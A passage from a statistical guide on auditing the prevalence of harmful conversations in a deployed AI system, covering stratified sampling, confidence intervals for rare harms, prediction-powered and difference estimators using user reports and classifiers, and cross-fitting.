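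Stratified sampling divides the list into groups, called strata, and takes a separate simple random sample from each. Suppose an automated classifier flags 2% of the million conversations in the running example, and these include 60% of the harmful ones. Then 6,000 of the 20,000 flagged conversations (30%) are harmful, compared with 4,000 of the other 980,000 (0.41%).

If the auditor splits 10,000 labels in proportion to the size of each stratum, 200 go to flagged conversations, and the standard error falls from 0.10 points to 0.09. The best split gives each stratum labels in proportion to WS, where W is the stratum's share of all conversations and S = √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of its labels, p being its harm rate:

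Flagged: 0.02 × 0.458 = 0.0092

Not flagged: 0.98 × 0.0638 = 0.0625

The flagged stratum accounts for 12.8% of the sum of the two products, so it gets about 1,280 of the 10,000 labels. The standard error is that sum divided by the square root of the number of labels, 0.0717/100, or about 0.072 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 19,300 labels to reach the same standard error.

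The conversations that the classifier does not flag get 87% of the labels because they contain the harm it missed. Even with this split, they account for 87% of the remaining variance. Putting 9,000 labels into the flagged stratum and 1,000 into the rest would find far more harmful conversations, but the estimate of the 4,000 missed harms would then rest on about four examples. The standard error would be 0.20 points, twice what it would be without a classifier.

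The auditor has to guess the two harm rates before drawing the sample, perhaps using last month's audit. A bad guess, like a poor risk score, makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Once the labels are in, the auditor can use the classifier's score again to improve the estimate further.

### How the large platforms do it

Facebook and YouTube have published audits of this kind for years, using views as the sampling unit. A post seen a million times is therefore a million times more likely to be sampled than a post seen once (Facebook, 2019). Facebook samples more heavily where it expects violations, has people label the sampled views, and reports each result as a 95% range. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity at 0.07–0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10–0.11% two quarters earlier.

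YouTube's figure is the violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. Barnett (2021) reviewed the method in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*. Google paid for the review, which relied on the company's descriptions rather than its data. YouTube sorts views into four strata by a classifier's score and puts views of unscored videos in a fifth stratum. People review thousands of views a day, and YouTube revises daily how it splits those views among the strata, using violation rates from the previous 90 days.

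Barnett tested the method on an invented day with 4,000 labels and a true rate of 0.20%. The lowest-risk stratum had 80% of the views and got 2,098 labels, while the highest-risk one had 1% of the views and got 256. The standard error was 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample. Using nine strata instead of five reduced it only to 0.052. A single day's estimate is therefore very noisy, but averaging 91 such days would give a margin of error of about 0.011 points, close to the 0.01 that YouTube published for early 2021.

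Google's *Transparency Report* puts the rate at 0.63–0.72% for the last quarter of 2017 and 0.08–0.09% for the last quarter of 2024. Rates are hard to compare over such a long period if the rules change. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, stricter rules on gambling content in early 2025 caused a slight increase in the rate.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found published figures of this kind only for Facebook, YouTube and Snap. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI companies should publish the same kind of statistics, and that this is feasible because it only requires analysing a small sample of interactions. A small sample is enough for a harm that occurs in 1% of interactions, but much rarer harms need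 far larger samples.

### One harmful conversation with a huge weight

Auditors who have risk scores may be tempted to ignore conversations that look safe. Suppose the auditor considers half of the million conversations very safe and draws each of them with probability 1 in 10,000, which yields about 50 labels. Suppose also that 200 conversations in this half are in fact harmful.

In 98 audits out of 100, none of the 200 conversations enters the sample, and the estimate is too low by 0.02 percentage points. In almost all the others, one enters and stands for 10,000 conversations, which adds a full percentage point to an estimate that should be 1%. These errors cancel on average, so the estimator is unbiased. But these 200 conversations alone contribute a standard error of 0.14 points, more than the total for a simple random sample. In the 98 audits that miss them, the auditor would also report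 too narrow a confidence interval, because nothing in the data shows this source of error.

Drawing only one conversation per user, to avoid clustering, can cause the same problem. If the auditor picks a tenth of all users and one conversation from each, any given conversation from a user who had 5,000 has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being drawn. If one is drawn and turns out to be harmful, the estimate rises by five percentage points.

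The simplest protection is a minimum inclusion probability. Raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 in the "very safe" half would take about 950 more labels and cut that half's standard error from 0.14 points to 0.03. Capping the weights after the draw needs no extra labels but biases the estimate. With a cap of 1,000, the 200 harmful conversations would count as 20 on average.

Dobi and colleagues warn that a few heavily weighted posts can move a day's estimate when violations are very rare. They monitor this with Kish's effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is now the weight each sampled item carries in the estimate. This is useful for detecting uneven weights but is a poor measure of precision, because it ignores where the harm is. In the stratified audit above, it comes to about 9,050, which would mean the classifier had made the audit slightly less precise. The audit is actually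 as precise as a simple random sample of 19,300.

### How many labels a rare harm needs

A standard error of 0.01 points is excellent for a harm rate of 1% and useless for a rate of 0.001%. For rare harms it makes more sense to set a target relative to the rate. If e is the standard error divided by the harm rate, a simple random sample needs

n = (1 − θ)/(θe²)

labels. The table below gives the number for e = 10%, along with what an audit of 10,000 would yield. The last column assumes a classifier that flags 2% of conversations and catches 60% of the harm, as before. All the label counts assume a system with many more conversations than labels.

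| Harm rate | Harmful conversations expected in 10,000 | Chance of none in 10,000 | Labels for a 10% relative error | The same, stratified by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | Practically zero | 9,900 | 5,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 100,000 | 54,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 1 million | 540,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 10 million | 5.4 million |

When the true harm rate is 1 in 100,000, nine audits in ten contain no harmful conversations and give an estimate of zero. Most of the others contain exactly one and give an estimate of 0.01%, ten times the true rate. A company that published only these estimates would report long runs of zeros and an occasional alarming spike, even though the harm rate had not changed.

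In the running example, a harm this rare would affect 10 conversations in the month, and the auditor would have to read about 909,000 of the million to reach a relative error of 10%. (This is less than 10 million because the error disappears as the sample approaches the whole population.)

McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, get nearly the same sample size, 9.6 million labels, by requiring a 95% margin of error of 20% of the rate, which is about the same as a relative standard error of 10%. They consider margins of up to 50% of the rate reasonable, and a 50% margin would need 1.5 million labels. They also show that with 600 labels, the sample size of an opinion poll, the usual 95% interval contains a true rate of 1 in 1,000 only 45% of the time, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 only 6% of the time.

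A better classifier reduces the number of labels needed only if it misses very little harm. One that flagged 0.1% of conversations and caught 99% of the harm would cut the 5.4 million labels to about 170,000. Another option is to use cheaper, automated labels. Pinterest's automated system labels more than a million items a day, so it would take less than ten days to label 10 million. But when harms are this rare, an automated judge's mistakes matter more than sampling error. If 1 in 100,000 conversations were harmful and the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless ones, it would raise ten false alarms for every real harm.

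Detecting a change in the harm rate takes more labels than estimating the rate once, because a change is the difference between two estimates and each has error. With two monthly audits of 10,000 each, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to about 0.6%, and would probably miss a smaller one. Pinterest uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, to detect weekly relative changes of 5% to 6.5% in the rate.

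### Intervals when the audit contains little or no harm

The usual 95% interval, known as the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the harmful share of the audit. If reviewers find no harm, p̂ is zero and so is the margin, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. If they find one harmful conversation in 10,000, it runs from −0.01% to 0.03%.

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. It keeps every harm rate under which the observed count would not be too surprising. When reviewers find nothing, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which an empty audit would happen only 5% of the time:

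(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If an audit of 10,000 labeled conversations finds no harm, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.03%. The upper end of a two-sided interval is 0.037%, because that interval allows only 2.5% on each side. The auditor can therefore say that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, but this bound is loose if the real rate is 1 in 100,000, thirty times lower. If the audit finds one harmful conversation, the two-sided exact interval runs from 0.0003% to 0.056%.

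The exact interval's coverage never falls below 95% and is usually higher, so the interval is wider than necessary. McGrath and Burke find that it needs about 40% more labels than the alternatives when the target margin is 40% of the rate. Wilson's interval, from 1927, is a popular compromise. It uses the same normal approximation as the Wald interval, but computes the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at p̂, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when the count is zero. For an audit of 10,000 that finds no harms, it runs from 0% to 0.038%. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) recommends the exact interval when coverage must be guaranteed and Wilson's otherwise. A company that reports a safety figure to a regulator should use the exact interval, because one that is too narrow can hide harm.

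The bootstrap doesn't help when the audit finds no harm. It estimates uncertainty by redrawing samples from the labels already collected, so every redrawn sample would also contain no harm. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem at Facebook, which could collect only about 1,000 labels per policy per day. The team pooled up to 30 days of labels and, for the rarest violations, reported an upper bound instead of an estimate. They also replaced the bootstrap with a Bayesian method that groups posts by classifier score and gives each group a small prior allowance for violations, so that a group with no observed violations isn't assigned a rate of zero. In simulations with a true rate of 3 in 10,000, the Bayesian upper bounds were reliable from about 20,000 labels, while the bootstrap's were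 still too low too often. With fewer labels, the Bayesian method tended to overestimate the rate because the prior had more influence.

### Intervals for weighted audits

The exact interval assumes every label has the same weight, which is not true of a stratified audit. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) adapts a method that Fay and Feuer designed for rates of disease. Their method treats the estimate as a weighted sum of Poisson counts and derives the limits from a gamma distribution. Its upper limit allows for events the sample missed by adding one imaginary event with the largest weight in the sample.

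If the audit finds no harm, the 95% upper bound under their method is about three times the largest weight, divided by N. This gives 0.03% again for the simple random audit, where every weight is 100, and 0.034% for the stratified audit, where unflagged conversations have a weight of 112. The classifier nearly halved the variance when harm was common, but it slightly worsens the bound when the audit finds no harm. With a largest weight of 10,000, as in the "very safe" half above, the bound would be 3%.

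Other intervals are valid at any sample size and do not assume normally distributed errors. The simplest use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only the range of possible values, but they are far too wide for rare harms. With 10,000 equally weighted labels, their margin is 1.4 percentage points whatever the harm rate, while the normal approximation gives 0.2 points at a rate of 1%.

Such guarantees can require even more labels when inclusion probabilities are small or unequal. *On Nonasymptotic Confidence Intervals for Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) studies Horvitz–Thompson estimates in experiments, where the treated group is a random draw from the participants, much as an audit is a random draw from the conversations. Earlier intervals based on Hoeffding's work had an effective sample size of nπ², where n is the number of participants and π the chance of treatment.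 The new intervals raise it to nπ. For an audit that draws 1% of a million conversations, this increases the effective sample size from 100 labels to 10,000. *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions* (2026) gives intervals with a stronger guarantee than the normal approximation, without requiring the range of the data to be known. But harm labels are always 0 or 1, so the range is already known, and the guarantee applies only as the population grows without limit, so it is of little help to an auditor whose one sample contains no harms.

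The most useful of these methods for audits comes from accounting. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to estimate what fraction of a company's reported money is misstated while checking as few transactions as possible. The method works as if a separate gambler were betting against each possible value of that fraction. Each gambler starts with $1 and bets before each check, at odds that would be fair if the value were correct. If it is correct, its gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The 95% confidence interval consists of the values whose gamblers have not yet reached $20.

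This guarantee holds after every check, so an auditor can look at the interval as the labels come in and stop once it is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval used this way would cover the true rate less than 95% of the time, because the auditor gets many chances to stop at a misleading moment. The method also allows the inclusion probabilities to change during the audit, so the auditor can use a risk score to set them for the next draw. For a simple random audit of fixed size, the exact interval already guarantees coverage and is easier to explain. The betting method is worth the added complexity when the weights are unequal or the auditor wants the option to stop early.

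## Estimating the rate when the audit is labelled for harm

The weighted estimates so far use only the conversations that reviewers have read. In layout (a) the operator also has the recorded features of the other 990,000 conversations and knows which of them users reported. That information can make the estimate more precise without biasing it.

### Predict everything, then correct

The operator starts with a prediction rule that takes a conversation's features xᵢ and its report indicator Rᵢ and returns a predicted chance of harm, mᵢ. The rule could be a regression fitted to last month's audit, or a language model acting as a judge. The operator applies it to all N conversations and averages the results. That average is biased whenever the rule is, so the operator also takes the prediction error yᵢ − mᵢ of each audited conversation, weights it by 1/πᵢ and adds the average error:

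θ̂ = (1/N) Σ mᵢ + (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ)/πᵢ,

where the first sum covers all N conversations and the second only the audited ones. Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator.

For example, a crude rule might predict a 50% chance of harm for reported conversations and 1% for the rest, which averages 1.098% over the million conversations. The audit should contain about 20 reported conversations, but by chance it contains 28. Reviewers find 14 of those harmful, along with 90 of the other 9,972, so the plain audit estimate is 1.04%. The rule's average over the audited conversations is 1.137%, which is 0.097 points higher than the rate reviewers found. Subtracting this error from the rule's overall average gives a difference estimate of 1.098 − 0.097 = 1.00%, which is lower than the plain audit estimate because it corrects for the extra reported conversations in the audit.

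### Why the reporting mechanism drops out

The true harm rate equals the average prediction over all N conversations plus the average prediction error over all N. Subtracting this from the formula above leaves an expression that An, Dagdoug and colleagues (2026), in *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data*, use as their starting point:

θ̂ − θ = (1/N) Σ (Iᵢ/πᵢ − 1)(yᵢ − mᵢ), summing over all N conversations.

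Iᵢ/πᵢ averages 1 over repeated draws, as in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, so every term averages zero. This holds for any fixed prediction rule, even an inaccurate one.

This argument doesn't depend on the probability that a user sends a report, because Rᵢ enters only through the prediction. Users' reasons for reporting affect how well the reports predict harm, and therefore how precise the estimate is, but they can't bias it.

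"Fixed" here means that the rule would be the same whichever conversations the auditor drew. A model trained on user reports is fixed in this sense, because the reports do not depend on the draw. A model trained on this audit's own labels needs cross-fitting, because those labels change with the draw.

The same expression explains what double robustness means in this layout. In its general form, a doubly robust estimator uses an estimated probability π̂ᵢ of entering the labelled sample, and its average error is

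(1/N) Σ (πᵢ/π̂ᵢ − 1)(yᵢ − mᵢ).

This is zero if the probabilities are right. It is also close to zero if the predictions are right on average among conversations with the same features, as long as the mistakes in the probabilities depend only on those features. The auditor chose the probabilities πᵢ, so they are right by design, and this is zero even if the outcome model's predictions are completely wrong.

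Suppose the model is completely wrong. An analyst trains it on the 1,990 reports but gives it no useful features, so it predicts the harmful share of those reports, 50.25%, for every conversation in the log. If the harmful share of the audit is 1.04%, the average error in the audit is 1.04 − 50.25 = −49.21 points, and the corrected estimate is 50.25 − 49.21 = 1.04%. This is the same as the plain audit estimate and has the same standard error, so the model adds nothing.

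The model's constant error cancels exactly only if the audit's weights add up to N, as they do in a simple random or stratified sample. Under Poisson sampling, the number of audited conversations varies by about 1%, and the effect of this large error varies with it. The estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be 0.5 points instead of 0.1. Dividing the correction by the sum of the weights instead of by N makes the constant error cancel again and adds only negligible bias in an audit of this size.

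### How much precision the reports add

The variance formula is the Horvitz–Thompson one with yᵢ − mᵢ in place of yᵢ. For a simple random sample, the variance is about S²/n, where S² is now the variance of the prediction errors across all N conversations. The figures below omit the factor 1 − n/N, which would lower every standard error by half a percent. The estimate from the audit alone has a standard error of 0.0995 points.

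The simplest way to use the reports is as a feature, without reading them. If the rule predicts the actual harm rates, 50.3% for reported conversations and 0.9% for the others, the variance falls by 4.9% and the standard error falls to 0.0970 points. The 4.9% is the square of the correlation between reporting and harm, which is 0.221. The same correlation made the report-only estimate 49 points too high. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that, in general, predictions whose squared correlation with the labels is R² reduce the number of labels needed by a fraction of about R², assuming there are many more predictions than labels and the predictions are given the best possible weight.

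Reviewers could also read and label every report. The statisticians Jae Kwang Kim and Siu-Ming Tam worked out the resulting estimator in *Data Integration by combining big data and survey sample data*. It counts the volunteers exactly and uses the random sample only for everyone else:

θ̂ = (1/N) [T + (N − M) p̂],

where M is the number of reports, T the number that reviewers confirm as harmful, and p̂ the weighted harmful share of the audited conversations that nobody reported. With the audit above, this gives (1,000 + 998,010 × 90/9,972)/1,000,000 = 1.00%. It is a difference estimator in which the "prediction" for a reported conversation is the reviewer's verdict, so the error there is always zero.

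The gain follows from the formula. Only unreported conversations now contribute to the variance, and they contribute (1 − M/N) p(1 − p)/n, where p is their true harm rate. If users report a share r of all harmful conversations, then (1 − M/N) p equals θ(1 − r). When harm is rare, 1 − p and 1 − θ are both close to 1, so the variance is about

θ(1 − r)/n instead of θ/n.

Labelling the reports reduces the variance by about the share of harms that users report. Here that share is 10% and the exact reduction is 9.9%, so the standard error falls from 0.0995 to 0.0944 percentage points. The width of a 95% interval falls from 0.39 to 0.37 points.

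Kim and Tam warn that their method is useful only if the volunteer sample covers a substantial part of the population. It covered 85% in their agricultural application, but user reports cover only 0.2% of conversations. If reported and unreported conversations were equally harmful, the gain would also be 0.2%. The gain is fifty times larger because users are more likely to report harmful conversations, which also made the estimate from reports alone unreliable.

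The automated classifier from the stratified audit, which flags 2% of conversations and catches 60% of the harm, can also serve as a predictor. The table shows what each source of information adds to a simple random audit of 10,000 conversations. The last row assumes that users are equally likely to report a harmful conversation whether or not the classifier flags it, and likewise for harmless ones.

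| Information added to the audit | Reduction in variance | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0995 |
| Report indicator, reports unread | 4.9% | 0.0970 |
| All 1,990 reports labelled | 9.9% | 0.0944 |
| Classifier flag | 17.3% | 0.0905 |
| Labelled reports and classifier flag | 24.4% | 0.0865 |

For a rare harm and a yes-or-no flag that is itself rare, the reduction is roughly the share of harms the flag catches multiplied by the share of flags that are correct. This is 10% × 50% = 5% for unread reports and 60% × 30% = 18% for the classifier. Chen, Guo and Li also show that when labels and predictions are both yes-or-no, no estimator using the same data can do better in large samples. But an auditor can do better by collecting different data. Using the classifier to choose which conversations to label, as in the stratified audit, lowered the standard error to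 0.072 points, compared with 0.0905 when the classifier is used only after the sample is drawn. Adding labelled reports would lower the stratified audit's standard error further, to about 0.068.

### Whether to read all the reports

Many companies already review user reports to fix problems or answer users, so the labels cost nothing extra. An operator that has to pay for the labels would do better to spend the money on labelling more randomly drawn conversations. About 20 of the 1,990 reports are already in the audit. Labelling the other 1,970 gives a standard error of 0.0944 points, while labelling 1,970 more randomly drawn conversations would give 0.0909.

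Kim and Tam derive a cost rule for this choice, assuming that the outcome varies about as much outside the volunteer sample as in the whole population. Under their rule, labelling reports here would be worthwhile only if each one cost less than 1% as much as an audit label. But the assumption understates the value of labelling complaints. Labelling all the reports improves the estimate as much as 1,100 extra audit labels would, so it is worthwhile if reviewing a report costs less than about 55% as much as reviewing a random conversation. Reports may be that much cheaper to review, since the user has often pointed out what went wrong.

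Labelling a random sample of the reports is better still. With 10,000 labels in total, the standard error is lowest, at 0.0953 points, when about 100 labels go to reported conversations and the rest to unreported ones. This gives most of the benefit of labelling every report without increasing the total number of labels.

None of this helps much with harms that users fail to notice or enjoy. In the earlier example of confirmed delusions, users disliked one harmful conversation in a thousand. Labelling the disliked conversations would cut the variance by about 0.1%. The estimate would remain unbiased, but almost all its information would come from the audit.

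### A test on rare crimes

Swedish hate-crime statistics have the same structure. When police officers file a crime report, they answer a prompt about whether they suspect a hate motive, and experts at a government agency then read every flagged report. The experts confirmed 2,695 hate crimes this way in 2022, but nobody had checked the roughly 1.46 million reports without a flag.

In *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025) trained a text classifier on reports from earlier years and drew 200 reports from 2022 with probabilities proportional to its predictions. From these they estimated that there were 6,051 hate crimes, with a standard error of 548. By that estimate, the police had flagged about 45% of the hate crimes and missed between 2,260 and 4,452. A simple random sample would have needed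 about 28,000 reports to be as precise.

They also tried the difference estimator, with less success. This time they split the reports by the classifier's verdict and read 100 from each group, finding 60 hate crimes in the group marked as hate crimes and none in the other, much larger group. Ordinary stratified estimation gave a total of 4,618 with a standard error of 263, which is far too small because the larger group, with no hate crimes in its sample, added nothing to the estimated error. Using the difference estimator in that group raised the total to 6,193 and the standard error to 1,220.

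The extra 1,575 hate crimes came entirely from the model's predictions, since the readers had found no hate crime in that group. The 100 reports they drew had lower predicted probabilities than the group as a whole, and the estimator adjusted for this. The adjustment is correct on average, but in a single sample without any positive labels the result depends heavily on chance differences between predictions. In simulations with a known total, the standard error was 203 for stratification with difference estimation, 116 for stratification alone and 600 for a simple random sample.

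Labelled reports are more useful in that situation because they give a lower bound on the harm rate. Suppose 100 of the million conversations contain some rare harm, users report 10 of them, and an audit of 10,000 finds none. The exact method then puts the rate among unreported conversations below 0.03% but does not rule out zero. The 10 confirmed reports show the overall rate is at least 0.001%. The operator can add this known part to the exact interval for the unreported part without weakening the interval's guarantee.

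### The same estimator under other names

In machine learning this method is called prediction-powered inference, after *Prediction-Powered Inference* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023). They call the average error in the labelled sample the "rectifier", and note that their formula for a mean is the difference estimator with equal weights. In *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, Mozer (2026) traces the estimator to Cassel, Särndal and Wretman (1976) and complains that the growing literature on prediction-powered inference doesn't fully acknowledge the earlier work.

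The two traditions differ mainly in what they treat as random. Unlike design-based inference, prediction-powered inference treats the conversations themselves as draws from an unlimited supply and estimates the harm rate of that supply. Its variance for a mean is

(variance of the errors)/n + (variance of the predictions)/N,

where the second term allows for the log being only a sample. With a million conversations that term is tiny, so the two approaches give nearly the same interval. They would come apart if reviewers labelled the entire log. This month's harm rate would then have no sampling error, while the underlying rate would still have a standard error of about 0.01 points, even if all conversations were independent. A regulator checking a published figure for last month wants the former, and a company forecasting next month wants something closer to the latter.

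The original method also assumes that every conversation is equally likely to be labelled, so it can't be used with most efficient audits. Later versions restore the weights. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) adds survey weights to the correction, and *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) combines a language model's labels for every document with expert labels for a sample drawn with known, unequal probabilities.

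### Choosing how much to rely on the predictions

Predictions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to harm make the estimate less precise. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that, when only a small share of the data has labels, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the labels alone if the variance of the predictions is more than twice their covariance with the labels.

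A model trained on reports can easily have this problem. Suppose its only feature is the classifier's flag, under the same assumption as in the last row of the table. Among flagged conversations, 98% of the reported ones are harmful, and among unflagged conversations 29% are. The model predicts these percentages for the whole log, where the true rates are 30% and 0.4%. The audit corrects the average, but the gap between the two predictions is still more than twice the true gap, so the standard error is 0.106 points, higher than with no model.

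The remedy is to scale the predictions down. Write ȳ for the harmful share of a simple random audit, m̄ for the average prediction in the audit and m̄ₙ for the average over all N conversations. Then

θ̂ = ȳ + λ(m̄ₙ − m̄).

The estimator reduces to the difference estimator when λ is 1 and to the plain audit estimate when λ is 0. In a large log, the best λ is the covariance between labels and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions. For the model above, it is 0.43, which reduces the gap to the correct size and lowers the standard error to 0.0905 points, the same as in the table.

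Survey statisticians have long estimated λ from the sample as a regression coefficient, and call the result the generalized regression estimator, or GREG. GREG can also use several features at once, and with a linear rule it needs only their totals over the log, rather than every conversation's features. This could suit an outside auditor if a company will share the audited conversations' features and the log totals but not the full log. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) derives the same formula for a mean, calls the choice of λ "power tuning", and extends the method to other quantities such as regression coefficients. It describes the resulting intervals as always improving on those from labels alone.

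Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that this is true only in large samples, because the analyst has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels. They study a version that estimates λ on half of the labels, applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves. If labels and predictions follow a normal distribution, this version beats the plain average only when their correlation exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2). With the report indicator's correlation of 0.221, about 45 labels would be enough.

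That rule of thumb is badly misleading for rare harms. In the running example, their exact formula for arbitrary data gives a break-even point of about 3,000 labels for the unread reports and about 430 for the classifier flag. An audit of 3,000 contains only about three harmful conversations that users had reported, and the estimate of λ depends mostly on those three. Even with 10,000 labels, estimating λ removes about 30% of the gain that the report indicator would otherwise give. Kim and Tam's estimator avoids this loss because a reviewer's verdict needs no scaling.

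Estimating λ and the harm rate from the same labels adds a small bias and produces standard errors that are too small. In an experiment by Mani and colleagues with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. An operator with a small audit can avoid the problem by taking λ from an earlier month.

### What has to hold

The proof that the estimate is unbiased uses the same mᵢ in both sums, so the operator must compute predictions the same way for the audit and the whole log. Mozer points out that language model providers often update their models without notice. If the old version of a judge scored the audit and a new version, whose scores average 0.3 points higher, scored the log, the estimate would be 0.3 points too high. Every one of the N conversations also needs features, so the operator has to fill in missing risk scores by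 a fixed rule, as Pinterest does when it draws its samples.

Reports have to match the log for the same reason. Suppose reviewers confirm 1,000 harmful reports, but half of them cannot be traced to a logged conversation. Kim and Tam's formula would include all 1,000 in T, and the untraceable half would be counted again in the audit as unreported harm, raising the estimate to 1.05%. Leaving untraceable reports out of both T and M makes the estimate unbiased again, though somewhat less precise.

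Guessing at the links is riskier. Kim and Tam simulated a population in which half the members were volunteers and the analyst had to infer who they were from other variables. Treating the guesses as correct produced a bias of 0.12, almost as large as the 0.14 from using the volunteers alone. Correcting for wrong guesses removed the bias but also most of the gain in precision. The standard error was 0.035, compared with 0.037 for the random sample alone and 0.024 with perfect links.

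The draw must also follow the recorded probabilities. The auditor may draw reported conversations more often, as long as πᵢ reflects it. But if a colleague adds 20 alarming complaints to the audit and records them with the standard probability of 1 in 100, each counts as 100 conversations and the plain estimate rises by 0.2 points. Better predictions may shrink this error but cannot be relied on to remove it. Song and colleagues found that when the chance of having a label depended on the outcome, every method they tried was biased, including the plain analysis of labelled cases.

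Comparing two AI models requires a separate correction for each. If the operator pools the audit errors from the old and new models, both estimates get the same correction. It cancels out of the difference, so the comparison depends entirely on the predictions. A judge that misses the new model's particular failures will make that model look safer than it is, and Mozer shows that extra labels do not reduce this bias.

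Finally, the audit must not cause reports. If reviewing a conversation triggered a message asking the user for feedback, users in the audit might report half of their harmful conversations instead of a tenth. The audit would then contain about 50 unreported harmful conversations instead of 90, while reporting in the rest of the log would be unchanged. Kim and Tam's formula would give a harm rate of about 0.61% instead of 1%. The operator can prevent this by using only reports that arrived before the audit began.

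## Training the prediction model by cross-fitting

The difference estimator is unbiased for any prediction rule that does not depend on which conversations the auditor drew. An operator may want to train the rule on the audit's labels, because only they represent both reported and unreported conversations, and because they reflect this month's users and AI model. But a rule trained on those labels depends on the draw, so the earlier proof does not apply to it.

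### What goes wrong when the audit trains the model

Write m̂ᵢ for the prediction that conversation i gets from a model trained on the whole audit. An and colleagues show that the average error of the estimate is then

−(1/N) Σ Cov(Iᵢ/πᵢ, m̂ᵢ), summing over all N conversations.

The covariance is positive if conversation i tends to get a higher prediction when it is in the audit. It is zero for a fixed rule, because the prediction is the same whether or not the conversation is audited.

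In an extreme case, the model memorises its training data and returns the correct label for every audited conversation and zero for all the others. The audit in the running example contains about 100 harmful conversations, so the predictions average about 100/1,000,000, or 0.01%. The prediction errors in the audit are all zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate. The standard error is computed from the same errors, so it is also zero. An and colleagues use a similar example to show that the estimate can stay wrong however large the audit is, unless it covers nearly the whole population.

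A milder memoriser still reproduces the audit labels, but predicts the audit's harmful share, instead of zero, for conversations outside the audit. The estimate then equals the plain audit estimate, which is unbiased. Auditing a harmful conversation raises the model's prediction for it and auditing a harmless one lowers it, but these effects cancel in the sum. The audit errors are still zero, however, so the computed standard error is zero when it should be 0.0995 points.

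This second kind of failure is more common. A model overfits when it follows its training data too closely to predict new cases equally well. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (Riaño, 2026) reviews two earlier studies of overfitted models in surveys. In both, the reported uncertainty was too small, but the estimate itself did not collapse.

### The algorithm

Cross-fitting removes the problem by never testing a model on conversations that helped to train it. Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions*, credit the idea to a 1986 paper by Anton Schick. *High-dimensional regression adjustments in randomized experiments* (2016) proposed a version called cross-estimation, which gives unbiased estimates of treatment effects even in small experiments. With five folds, the version for an audit works like this:

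1. Divide all 1,000,000 conversations at random into five folds of 200,000. Each fold contains about 2,000 audited conversations, about 20 of them harmful.
2. Set one fold aside and train a model on the audited conversations in the other four. That gives it about 8,000 labels, 80 of them harmful.
3. Use this model to predict harm for all 200,000 conversations in the fold set aside, whether audited or not.
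4. Do the same for each of the other folds, so that every conversation has one prediction.
5. Put these predictions into the difference estimator.

Write m̂ᵢ⁻ for the prediction from the model that left out conversation i's fold. The variance comes from the held-out errors eᵢ = yᵢ − m̂ᵢ⁻, which Dagdoug and Haziza (2025), in *Statistical Inference for a Finite Population Mean with Machine Learning-Based Imputation*, call "honest residuals". For a simple random sample the estimated variance is (1 − n/N)s²/n, where s² is the variance of the held-out errors across the audit. For Poisson sampling it is

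(1/N²) Σ (1 − πᵢ)eᵢ²/πᵢ², summing over the audited conversations.

With cross-fitting, the memorising model has no labels from the held-out fold, so it predicts zero for everything there. The held-out errors then equal the labels, and the operator gets the plain audit estimate with its usual standard error.

Every decision that uses labels must use only those in the training folds, including choosing features, tuning the model and deciding when to stop training. Riaño notes that if the held-out labels influence such a choice, refitting the chosen model on all the data does not remove the dependence. The same applies to a language model used as a judge. An employee who reads the judge's mistakes in the audit and rewrites its prompt to fix them has, in effect, trained it on the whole audit.

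### When cross-fitting is unnecessary

The operator doesn't need cross-fitting for a model trained only on user reports or on last month's audit. In the running example, about 20 conversations are both reported and audited, so a model trained on labelled reports will have been trained on their labels. This causes no bias, because the model would have been trained on those labels even if the auditor had drawn other conversations.

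An off-the-shelf language model is fixed too, as long as its prompt contains nothing from the audit. Chernozhukov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 predict the outcomes of a trial that gave some low-income adults $1,000 a month and others $50. One version of the prompt contained five worked examples from the trial, so the researchers left those participants out of the analysis. An operator can avoid excluding any audit data by taking the examples from an earlier month.

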